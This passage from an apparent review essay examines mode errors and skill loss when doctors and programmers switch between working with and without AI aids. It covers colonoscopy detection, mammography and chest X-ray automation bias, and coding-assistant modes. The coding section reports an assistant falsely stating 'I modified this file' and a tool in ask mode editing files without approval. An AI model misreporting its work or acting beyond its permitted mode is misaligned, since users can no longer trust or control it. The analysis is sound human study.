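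All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and no group worked without CADe throughout. For the inexperienced doctors, about 17 months passed on average between the first phase and the last, so improvement with practice may have hidden a loss. Averaging over a phase that lasted months could also hide a short dip just after the software was removed.

### Alternating compared with removal

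Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Alternating may therefore worsen unaided performance temporarily, and performance may recover once doctors stop using AI altogether. Yuichi Mori, an endoscopist at the University of Oslo, is an author of both studies.

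*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes the Polish result as a decline after the withdrawal of CADe, especially among less experienced endoscopists. But the centres were still using the software, and all 19 doctors were experienced. Whether the decline comes from withdrawal or from alternating matters for how hospitals schedule AI. If it comes from withdrawal, a hospital should avoid taking the aid away, but if it comes from alternating, taking the aid away might reverse it.

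If the explanation is right, unaided detection should suffer wherever doctors alternate. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this so far. A Japanese hospital installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it from January 2021 to December 2023. The doctors, 53 in all according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), worked in both. The researchers matched patients on characteristics such as age, sex and the reason for the examination, which left 2,356 in each group.

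They tracked performance with a running score that rises or falls after each examination, depending on whether the doctor finds an adenoma. A lasting change in performance shows up as a drift in the score. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations before CADe arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it. The others showed no significant change. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, gives detection rates of 40.5 percent with CADe and 32.4 percent without it.

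These doctors alternated for three years without a visible decline, which is evidence against Pedersen's explanation, at least as a general rule. But the study took place at one hospital and did not randomise patients, and according to the editorial, its research team included developers of CADe systems. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide some harm.

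The two groups of patients may have differed more than the matching suggests. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers without CADe. They suspect that CADe's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it, and thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are the more likely cause. If so, the patients examined without CADe may have had more to find, which would make unaided detection look better than it was.

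The Polish and Japanese results could also differ because of timing. The Polish study covered only the first few months of alternation, while the Japanese doctors had three years to get used to it. Perhaps alternating does harm at first and doctors then learn to adjust. Doctors in Japan could also tell from the room whether the software was available, whereas in Poland the same equipment had it on some days and not on others. Norman's theory of action would predict more intrusion from habit in Poland, where the surroundings stayed the same. Neither study tested these explanations.

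Evidence from two related settings does not point to harm either. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it, over each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The doctors trained with CADe found adenomas in 35.5 percent of examinations, and the others in 30.3 percent. With only three doctors in each group, individual differences could explain the gap. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, studied software that helps doctors judge what kind of polyp they have found. The accuracy of unaided judgements did not change significantly over four years while the software was in use at a Montreal hospital. But 12 of the 30 doctors never used the software in the study, so this is only partly evidence about people who alternate.

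### Did the doctors make a mode error?

The Polish doctors presumably knew when the AI was off, although Budzyń and colleagues do not report asking them. A screen without boxes could briefly leave a doctor unsure whether the AI is off or has found nothing. Lasting mode confusion is unlikely, though, because CADe marks normal lining often enough that a doctor would soon notice that the boxes were missing. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system, covered in AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, half thought the software gave too many false alarms.

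Doctors who know the AI is off could still make a mode error if they search out of habit as though a box would appear. *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022) shows what such a habit might look like. In the study, 21 people, about half of them novices, watched 29 short colonoscopy videos once with CADe and once without, three weeks apart, while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

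| Measure (median) | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the eyes travelled, all videos | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, videos without a polyp | 369 cm | 330 cm |
| Time to react to a polyp | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Normal lining mistaken for a polyp | 4 videos | 6 videos |

The software took only 1.16 seconds to mark a polyp, but people reacted no faster with its help. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants moved their eyes less because they were waiting for the software to draw a box. A doctor who did the same with the software off would be relying on help that wasn't there.

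However, the experiment measured behaviour while the aid was on and did not test what people do on a later day without it. The participants knew beforehand whether they would have CADe and moved their eyes more without it, so they could evidently adjust. One session of short videos is also too little to form the habits of a doctor who has used the software for months.

Less eye movement is not necessarily worse, either. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links slow eye movement to better detection, because a fast-moving gaze can skip over a small adenoma. Where doctors look may matter more than how far their eyes travel. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomised trial of a system that directed endoscopists' gaze towards the edges of the screen. Endoscopists found adenomas in 53.3 percent of examinations with the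 guidance and 39.2 percent without it, in about the same observation time. A habit of watching the wrong part of the screen could therefore plausibly lower the detection rate by several percentage points.

Doctors who replied to the Polish study disagreed about what the AI had changed. In one letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov used Troya's results to argue that endoscopists using AI look for its markings instead of for polyps. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, described a less alarming process they call *skill reallocation*, in which people practise part of a task less when a tool reliably takes it over and give their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining to the camera. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors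 need when the aid is missing or wrong.

Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it, which would be a loss of effort rather than skill. Their title refers to deskilling, but they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much within a few months. They say this to show that the passage of time did not explain the fall. By the same reasoning, a few months of part-time AI use is unlikely to have destroyed those skills. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and say that trials must establish whether the effect is real.

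A mode error caused by habit could explain the Polish result, but so could lower effort, haste or different patients. The existing records might narrow down the explanations, because a habit from the days with AI should do the most harm in the first examinations after a switch and less later in the day, whereas a change in the patients should affect all examinations equally.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

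Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under several conditions in random order. To test whether alternating does harm, every doctor could spend several months without CADe and several months with it switched on for a random half of the days. The researchers would then compare only the unaided examinations from the two periods. Half the doctors would start with each arrangement, so a change in the patients or the workload would affect both conditions equally.

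If an effect outlasted the mixed period, it would spoil the comparison for doctors who had that period first. A break between the periods would help, as would a separate group of doctors who never used the software. To test Pedersen's idea of recovery, researchers would also need to track detection weekly after the mixed period ended.

Detection rates alone would still not reveal a mode error. As with the driver in the rental car, researchers would also need to ask endoscopists whether the aid is on, use withdrawal times and eye tracking to record how they search, and tell them on a random half of the "off" days that no boxes will appear.

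Such a trial would be large but feasible. It would need about 820 unaided examinations in each condition to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half as large. Both numbers would need to be somewhat higher because examinations by the same doctor resemble each other.

### When the same doctors work both arms of a trial

Whether alternating lowers unaided detection affects how strong the evidence for CADe is. Many trials randomly assign patients to an examination with or without the software, and the same doctors may carry out both. Let A be the detection rate with the software, U the unaided rate of doctors who have never used it, and U′ the unaided rate of doctors who use it on other patients. When the same doctors do both, the trial measures A − U′, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software wants to know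 A − U. If alternating lowers unaided detection, U′ is smaller than U and the trial exaggerates the benefit.

In the Polish figures, the choice of control group reverses the apparent effect of AI. Within the second period, detection was about three percentage points higher with AI than without it (25.3 versus 22.4 percent). But detection with AI was about three points lower than in the period before the software arrived. All the doubts about that winter apply to this second comparison, so it does not show that AI made the doctors worse.

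Budzyń and colleagues suggest that published trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if doctors in the control arm had used it before. A meta-analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites found detection rates of 44.7 percent with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 36.7 percent without, whereas many studies of routine practice found no benefit. This pattern fits the suggestion, but routine practice also differs from trials in other ways, such as how consistently doctors turn the software on. Zhou considers the suggestion hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the control-arm doctors had used AI before. Not every trial found a large benefit, either. One described in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* had detection rates of 54.7 percent with CADe and 53.9 percent without.

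The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In their reply to Henry and East, the Japanese researchers suggest that doctors may have learned from the software and applied what they learned in their unaided examinations. U′ would then be larger than U, and a trial would understate the software's benefit.

Trials can avoid the problem by assigning doctors or whole centres, rather than patients, to CADe or no CADe. This requires more doctors, because differences between them no longer cancel out. A simpler but partial remedy is to measure each doctor's detection rate before the software is introduced, as the Polish centres did, and to take the same measurements at centres that never use it. If a few such centres had recorded their results in the winter of 2021–22, those results would have shown whether detection fell there too.

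## Mammograms and X-rays read with and without AI

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, also read some images with AI and others without it. Their work is easier to study than colonoscopy because X-rays and mammograms (X-rays of the breast) are still images. Researchers can choose images from patients whose diagnosis they already know, show them to the same person with and without AI, and record where that person looks. These studies therefore reveal more about how people search than the colonoscopy records do. But most of them test AI that is on and sometimes wrong, and few test what happens when it is missing.

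### How AI enters the reading

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist sees the AI's marks together with the image. In another, the radiologist first searches the image without the marks, then turns them on and looks again before deciding. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes this second arrangement as standard practice for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography, and says that in laboratory studies it has led to better cancer detection than showing the marks from the start.

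Some systems show marks only on request. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who had this option used it on only 34 percent of images. AI can also score each image and display the scores in the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist can then sort the queue by score and read the most suspicious images first.

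The absence of AI would cause different problems in each arrangement. If marks normally appear with the image, an unmarked image looks the same whether the AI found nothing or was off. A radiologist who has to turn on the marks is more likely to notice that nothing happens, but may already have made a hasty first search. With a sorted worklist, a radiologist used to finding normal images at the bottom might read those images quickly even on a day when the queue is in order of arrival, which would be a mode error. An image that the AI never analysed has no score, and a worklist that placed it among the low scores would make it look safe. These last two risks are inferred from the design, and nobody appears to have measured them.

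### Why one radiologist meets both kinds of image

An AI product may analyse only certain images, such as frontal chest X-rays of adults. A radiologist who uses it will read side views and children's X-rays without help, perhaps within minutes of reading an assisted image. Radiologists who work for several hospitals may find different software, or none, at each.

AI can also be missing when it is supposed to be on. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a trial of fracture-detection software in emergency departments and minor injuries units, lists software or network downtime, technical failure and images outside the software's intended use as reasons why an X-ray may go unprocessed. Clinicians will then follow usual care, so the trial's "AI on" condition will include some unassisted images. Each case will be logged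 centrally.

Other radiologists alternate on a schedule set for them. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) followed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital for four months. The hospital's system displayed AI results for chest X-rays in two of the months and automatically hid them in the other two.

### Lighter search when help is expected

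People may search an image less thoroughly if they know that computer-generated marks will appear later. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this with 52 non-experts in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* Each participant searched 100 artificial images for clusters of *microcalcifications*, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. One condition had no marks, and in the other, marks appeared after a first look. Eye tracking, which worked for 48 participants, showed that when they expected marks, they looked at significantly less of the image before the marks appeared.

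The marks helped people find the targets they highlighted. For unmarked targets, detection did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.38). The later journal version of the study also reports no significant difference (p = 0.59), so this experiment does not show that people missed more unmarked targets. The second look, after the marks appeared, may have made up for the lighter first one. According to Patterson and Kunar, other studies by Drew and colleagues (2020) and Kunar and colleagues (2017) did find that people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

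Du-Crow's participants did not make a mode error, because the marks they expected did appear. A less careful first look becomes a mode error only if the marks never appear and the radiologist signs the report anyway. A trial that treats such a first look as unaided reading may overestimate the benefit of the AI's marks. Colonoscopy trials may also overestimate the benefit of AI when the same doctors work in both arms.

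Experienced radiologists also search more selectively with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 of them read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5 percent of the breast, down from 11.1 percent without it, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers, up from 4.4. Their accuracy improved from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Searching less of the image was therefore reasonable with working AI, but it could be a poor habit to keep when reading without it.

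Shin and colleagues saw a similar adjustment in ordinary hospital work. Across 18,680 chest X-rays, radiologists read faster in the months with AI, but only on images where the software detected no abnormality. These took 10.8 seconds on average with the AI results visible and 13.1 seconds with them hidden. Images with a suspected abnormality took about 18.5 seconds either way. The radiologists apparently took a clear result as a reason to finish sooner.

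The radiologists may have saved some of the time by choosing easier images to read. In the months with AI, 37.4 percent of the images had a suspected abnormality, compared with 44.5 percent in the other months. Shin and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have used the scores in the worklist to pick easier images. The comparison above accounts for this only roughly, by separating images with and without a suspected abnormality. The study also did not measure whether the faster readings were correct.

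The hospital's records could still be used to test for mode errors caused by habit. If the habit of finishing early carried over, reading times for images without a suspected abnormality should be unusually short in the first days after the AI results disappeared and then lengthen. Shin and colleagues report only averages for each whole period.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Several studies have tested what radiologists do when the AI is on but wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists thought they were testing real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results. An experimenter read each result aloud, and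 the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared on the image.

The results were wrong for 12 images, including four that showed a cancer but were labelled "Normal". Without AI, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7 percent of readings of these four images. With the false results, the figure was 20.7 to 33.0 percent, depending on how the researchers presented the AI. These percentages come from a statistical model of only 20 readings in each session. The analysis left out one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

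Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real AI and 10 experienced readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme. The readers read 60 cases alone, then read them again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. An older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, summarised by Bernstein and colleagues, compared separate groups of readers with and without computer-aided detection (CAD).

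| Study | What the software indicated | Cancers found without AI | Same cancers found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Missed the cancer | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | "Normal" | 97% | 67–79% |
| Taib and colleagues | Missed the cancer | 71% (median reader) | 39% (median reader) |

All three studies found a loss, but its size is uncertain. In both newer studies, everyone read without AI first, so any other change between sessions would look like an effect of AI. In Taib's study, for example, readers may have become less willing to send anyone for further tests by the second round. That would explain why they missed more cancers and also raised fewer false alarms. On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 21 percent in the first round and 39 percent in the second, even though they could then see the AI's false marks.

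Another possible explanation is that the AI caused both results. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas but rated their suspicion at only 10 to 35 percent. Six of the 10 readers had wrongly marked an area on this mammogram without AI, and only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them, just as the absence of a mark may have reassured them about the missed cancers. Having half the readers start with AI would help separate these explanations.

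Eye tracking gives some evidence that readers also searched less with AI. On the cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. The difference is statistically significant but so small that it could hardly explain the whole drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The readers correctly believed that the AI was on but gave its result too much weight, so these errors are not mode errors. But a radiologist who doesn't notice that the AI never analysed an image also sees no marks, as when the AI has missed a cancer, and will probably read the image in the same way. Detection should therefore fall for unanalysed images too, though perhaps by a different amount, because the cancers in them aren't limited to those that AI finds hard to detect.

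### What a blank screen can mean

An image without marks invites the conclusion that the AI has checked it and found nothing. There are several other possibilities.

| Why there are no marks | What the radiologist can conclude |
|---|---|
| The AI analysed the image and found nothing | Cancer is less likely, though the AI misses some |
| The AI found something, but its score was too low to display | Cancer is less likely than in a marked image, but the AI had some suspicion |
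| The AI does not look for this kind of abnormality | Nothing about that abnormality |
| The AI did not analyse the image because it is an unsupported type | Nothing |
| The analysis failed, or its result did not reach the screen | Nothing |
| Somebody has switched off or hidden the marks | Nothing |

The second and third rows depend on details that a radiologist may not remember. The software in Taib's study displayed only areas that scored at least 10 out of 100. The chest X-ray software in Shin's study checked for eight kinds of abnormality, but an earlier study used a version that checked for three. An unmarked image therefore ruled out fewer kinds of abnormality at a hospital that still had the older version.

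A blank screen carries a higher risk of cancer if the AI never analysed the image than if it analysed the image and marked nothing. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have cancer and that the AI marks 80 percent of cancers and 10 percent of normal images. About one in 450 patients whose images it analysed and left unmarked then has cancer, compared with one in 100 patients whose images it never analysed. If the AI fails to run on 5 percent of images, those images contain about 21 percent of the cancers behind blank screens. A radiologist who gives every blank screen the same brief look therefore gives patients with unanalysed images far less attention than their risk warrants.

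This is the same problem as the unlit blind-spot lamp and the empty altitude window in the MD-88, but a radiology image offers fewer clues than the road or the aircraft's behaviour. An overlooked tumour does not become apparent within seconds, and the patient may not return until it causes symptoms. As in colonoscopy, readers may notice a long outage from the lack of false marks, but they cannot tell this way that the AI has skipped a single image.

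### Failures in clinical use

AI sometimes fails to analyse images in hospitals. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports on technical monitoring of one system, in which most defects were incomplete analyses of images. The causes included mammography machine settings, wrong examination parameters entered by technicians, faults in the hospital's image archive and errors by the AI's developers. Defects were most common in the first five months and became less frequent overall, but they rose again in months 12 and 19, so hospitals can't assume that such failures will end after the early months of use.

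These are failures of analysis, and the report does not show whether radiologists noticed them. No published case appears to establish that a radiologist mistook an unprocessed image for one the AI had cleared. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because to find one, a hospital would need to discover a missed cancer, check whether the AI had run on that image, and ask what the radiologist had believed at the time, perhaps years earlier.

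Few hospitals seem to have been able to do this. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) says there are few reports of practical experience with monitoring such software. Ten participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation.

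AI can also keep producing results after they have become less reliable. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, includes a case study of children misdiagnosed after AI software was used outside its intended purpose, and another on updates to AI software or scanners. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warned in an editorial on Taib's research that even experienced colleagues might overlook a change in performance after such an update. An update can create a new mode in the strict sense, even if nothing on the screen looks different, because relying on an unmarked image was reasonable before the update and may not be afterwards.

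### A message on every image

Having the AI report a result for every image would let readers notice when an analysis is missing, but Patterson and Kunar's experiments suggest that the wording of such messages can itself cause missed cancers. They trained 152 students who were not radiologists to recognise simulated cancers in mammograms, then divided them among four versions of a task. Each student judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software displayed a short message beside the image rather than marking a location. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal images.

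| Version | Message on a suspicious image | Message on any other image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message (versions 3 and 4) than when only suspicious ones did. Putting messages on every image also widened the gap in misses between unflagged and flagged cancers, as one would expect if reading "Cancer Absent" led people to stop looking. Students missed the fewest cancers overall with version 1. The false alarm rate hardly differed between versions.

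The gap between unflagged and flagged cancers was larger when the warning read "Cancer Present" than when it read "Cancer Likely", so the definite wording made people depend more on the software. Yet people did best overall with version 1, partly because they were better at telling cancers from normal tissue with the definite wording. In version 2, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any version was better than working alone. The students also saw far more cancers than radiologists do in screening and had only one picture per patient.

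The software never failed to run in this experiment, so in versions 1 and 2 the absence of a message always meant that it had found nothing. The results therefore concern how far people trust a working aid and don't measure mode errors. If radiologists react as the students did, a hospital that adopts version 1 will get a more careful search of unflagged images but lose the signal that would reveal an outage. Version 3 would reveal the outage, but radiologists would miss more cancers when the software is working.

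That choice may be avoidable, because a message can confirm that the software has analysed the image and give no opinion on whether there is cancer. Patterson and Kunar did not test a neutral message like this. Status displays also raise further design problems.

### How often the AI has to run

An invented example shows how missing AI can cancel its benefit. Suppose a careful radiologist working alone finds 90 percent of cancers. With AI, the radiologist gets used to a lighter search, which would find only 75 percent if the AI were missing. The AI marks 80 percent of cancers, including 80 percent of those the light search misses, and the radiologist accepts every correct mark. The light search with AI then misses 25% × 20% = 5 percent of cancers and finds 95 percent, compared with 90 percent for careful reading alone.

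Now suppose that the AI runs on only a share c of the cases. When it is missing, the radiologist notices in a share n of those cases and searches carefully, and otherwise searches lightly. The overall share of cancers found is

D = 0.95c + (1 − c) × (0.90n + 0.75(1 − n))

For the arrangement to match careful reading without AI, D must be at least 0.90, which requires

c ≥ 0.15(1 − n) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15n)

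| Share of absences noticed | Cancers found when the AI is missing | Cases on which the AI must run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | At least 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | At least 60% |
| All | 90% | Any share |

An average detection rate of 90 percent can conceal harm to particular patients. Suppose 400 people have cancer and the AI runs on the images of only 300 of them, but nobody notices when it is missing. The radiologist finds 285 cancers in the first group and 75 among the other 100, a total of 360. Careful reading without AI would also have found 360, but 270 in the first group and 90 in the second. The radiologist therefore finds 15 more cancers in the first group and 15 fewer in the second, where the chance of a missed cancer rises from 10 to 25 percent.

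The average detection rate becomes an even worse guide as the AI becomes more reliable. If the AI runs on 98 percent of cases, a radiologist who never notices when it is missing finds 94.6 percent of cancers overall, and one who always notices finds 94.9 percent. A hospital would hardly detect that difference in its statistics, but patients in the remaining 2 percent would still face the higher risk. If the software regularly fails on certain images, such as an unsupported view, the same kinds of patients will face that risk each time.

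The assumption that AI catches 80 percent of the cancers a light search misses is optimistic, because cancers that are hard for people to see may also be hard for software. If AI caught only 60 percent of them, a light search with AI would find 90 percent of all cancers, the same as careful reading alone, and any unnoticed outage would make the arrangement worse than having no AI. Under the original assumptions, a radiologist who kept searching carefully with AI would find 98 percent and would lose nothing by overlooking an outage. But that gives up the time saved by searching lightly, which is part of the reason for using AI.

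### Reading after the AI is withdrawn

The example also assumes that radiologists who notice the AI is missing return at once to a fully careful search, but there has been little research on whether they do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on unaided performance after AI use, the Polish colonoscopy study in which detection fell. A radiology study that the review does not count suggests the assumption may be too optimistic.

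*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) followed three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots in the lungs that are sometimes cancer. The radiologists stopped using AI for the study. Each then reread chest scans that they had reported before they had AI, and reread them again after three months without it.

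| Reading of the same 980 scans | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original reports, before AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| First rereading, just after AI use stopped | 260 (26.5%) |
| Second rereading, after three months without AI | 423 (43.2%) |

Because the scans were the same each time, a change in patients can't explain the fall, as it might in the Polish study. The recovery also makes lasting deskilling unlikely. The radiologists knew that the AI was off, which largely rules out mode confusion. They may have formed a habit of relying on the AI's marks, and that habit may have weakened after some months without them. The Norwegian colonoscopy study could have missed a temporary dip like this.

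However, the original reports were part of patients' care, whereas the rereadings were done for research from the images alone, so the radiologists may have taken less trouble over tiny nodules. That could explain the initial fall but not the later rise, because both rereadings took place under the same conditions. The rise could instead reflect practice, memory of the scans, or a greater readiness to report doubtful spots. Wu and colleagues had no independent record of which nodules were there, so reporting more of them does not necessarily mean reading more accurately. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less. A comparison group that reread scans without ever having used AI would have helped settle these questions.

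Results with beginners are more encouraging. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to judge whether lung nodules on scans were cancerous. In one experiment, trainees who had AI for only the first 15 of 30 test cases did better on the last 15 than trainees who never had it. In another, trainees who saw AI results only during a short workshop did slightly better without AI afterwards than those who saw none (71.0 against 67.8 percent).

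The AI in these experiments outlined each nodule and gave a probability of cancer, so trainees could compare its output with the image and learn which features mattered. They also had little skill to lose, and 15 cases were too few to form a habit of relying on it. Wu's radiologists already knew how to find nodules and had relied on AI for more than two years.

The tasks also differed, because the trainees in He's study had to judge a nodule, while the radiologists in Wu's had to find one. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks should harm searching more than judging. The trainees had also seen an AI result for every case, so they would almost certainly have noticed when the results stopped. The experiment shows that a period with AI can improve later unaided work, but it does not test what happens when the AI stops without any sign that it has.

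## Programming and problem-solving with and without an assistant

Programmers can choose much of the time whether their software is on, whereas radiologists and endoscopists often cannot. Programming tools also offer several modes that differ in how much the software may do by itself. Some of these modes look almost the same on the screen, and users have reported mistaking one for another.

### How programmers alternate

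The simplest form of help is completion, in which the editor suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types. GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, also has a chat panel, and *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) describes its three modes. Ask mode answers questions, edit mode proposes changes to files the programmer has selected, and agent mode picks the files itself and also proposes commands to run. Some tools add a plan mode. In *VibeJam* (2026), a programming platform for research, the user and the AI use this mode to work out a written specification for a large change, and the agent changes the code only when the user tells it to build.

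Many programmers use more than one assistant mode. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), a study of programmers who use screen readers, 12 of 15 participants said they often used ask mode, 10 agent mode and 5 edit mode. One of them liked to discuss a plan in ask mode before letting Copilot change any files. Others seem to switch from one session to the next. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real sessions with coding agents, found that in most of them the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it.

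Programmers also lose their assistant without choosing to, when the service goes down, an employer forbids sending code to an outside company, or an examiner forbids AI altogether. How soon they notice depends on the kind of assistant. They discover that a chat assistant is unavailable the first time they try to ask it a question. Code completion normally appears unprompted, so its absence is as easy to miss as the absence of the blind-spot lamp.

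### Half an hour in the wrong mode

One of the clearest reports of a mode error with modern AI is *Cursor stopped editing my files*, a short post on the forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. The user had been asking for changes for half an hour. Each time, the chat displayed "I modified this file", but the file stayed the same. Restarting the program and rebooting the computer did not help. The user then found the cause: "It switched to ask mode instead of agent mode."

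The user kept making requests that suited agent mode while the editor was in ask mode, which only produces text. They looked for a technical fault and plainly did not know which mode was active, so this was a mode error caused by mode confusion. The user was relying on assistance that was absent, like the pilots who typed a new flight path into the computer but never activated it.

The message made the confusion last longer because it stated that the work was done, whereas the MD-88 captain had only a blank window to go on. The only evidence against the message was the unchanged files, which a software fault would have explained just as well. The post doesn't explain how the mode changed. The user may have pressed a key by accident, or the editor may have changed mode by itself.

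It did little harm because unchanged files are easy to spot. But a programmer who asked for a small security fix late in the day, read the message and went home might not notice for weeks that the files hadn't changed.

### When the tool does not match its label

Users can also make the opposite mistake and assume the assistant can't edit when it can. In *Cursor CLI in ask mode made changes*, a user of Cursor's command-line version switched from agent mode to ask mode and asked for a change, expecting the tool to reply that this required agent mode. Instead, it made the changes without asking for approval. A Cursor employee replied that this was a known issue with some AI models and suggested phrasing requests as questions, such as "How would you add a copyright notice?"

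It is debatable whether this user made a mode error. The user had selected ask mode and knew it, so in the ordinary sense the user was not confused about the mode and the software was at fault. Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, this does count as mode confusion, because the tool did something the user believed ask mode did not allow. A clearer indicator would not have helped, because it would have read "Ask", which the user already knew.

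In *Switching from agent to ask while cursor processes a request*, another user would send an editing request in agent mode and, while it was running, select ask mode to write the next question. The switch also applied to the running request, which lost the ability to edit files, and this stopped the job. The user had assumed that a request keeps the mode in which it was sent, and the selector did not indicate that it also affected work in progress. A Cursor employee confirmed the bug.

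The display can also be wrong. According to a Cursor employee in *Switching Between Modes*, the mode on the screen can stop matching the mode the AI model receives when someone switches modes within a conversation. One suggested remedy was to write "You are in Agent mode" in the request itself. The user who started *Agent doesn't realize what mode it's on* was already adding such a line to every prompt. With these tools, the mode the user has in mind, the mode on the display, and the instructions the model is working under can all differ, so even a user who reads the display carefully can be mistaken about the mode.

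xAI's coding agent is designed to enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, without asking the user's permission, according to the company's documentation page *Plan Mode*. This is the kind of uncommanded change that surprised pilots. Shift+Tab switches the agent from normal mode to plan mode, then to an automatic mode if there is one, then to a mode that always approves the agent's actions. Someone in normal mode who wants a plan presses the keys once. If the agent has already entered plan mode and the user does not notice, the same press skips planning and selects a mode with fewer checks. This risk is inferred from the documented order of the modes, and no published report describes it happening. Anthropic's Claude Code also uses Shift+Tab to change which actions the agent may take without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

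Some developers have responded by removing a mode. An early version of the tool described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) put the agent into a restricted planning mode. The agent sometimes failed to leave that mode, and nothing could be edited until a person stepped in. In the later version, the main agent always stays in its normal mode and passes the planning to a separate helper that cannot edit files. The user still approves or rejects the plan, but no longer has to track which mode the main agent is in.

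### Has anyone counted these errors?

Nobody appears to have counted how often programmers mistake the mode of a coding tool. Forum posts, like Norman's collection of slips, show that such errors happen but not how often. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions but has no category for developers' mistakes about the mode. It classifies ways the agent departed from what the developer wanted, such as unrequested actions and inaccurate reports of its own work.

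In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) come closest to counting mode errors. They screened 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024 between anonymous users and a free chat assistant. The assistant could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. In 450 of the conversations, about 4 percent, the user made a request that assumed an ability the assistant lacked, such as asking it to use data from a web address.

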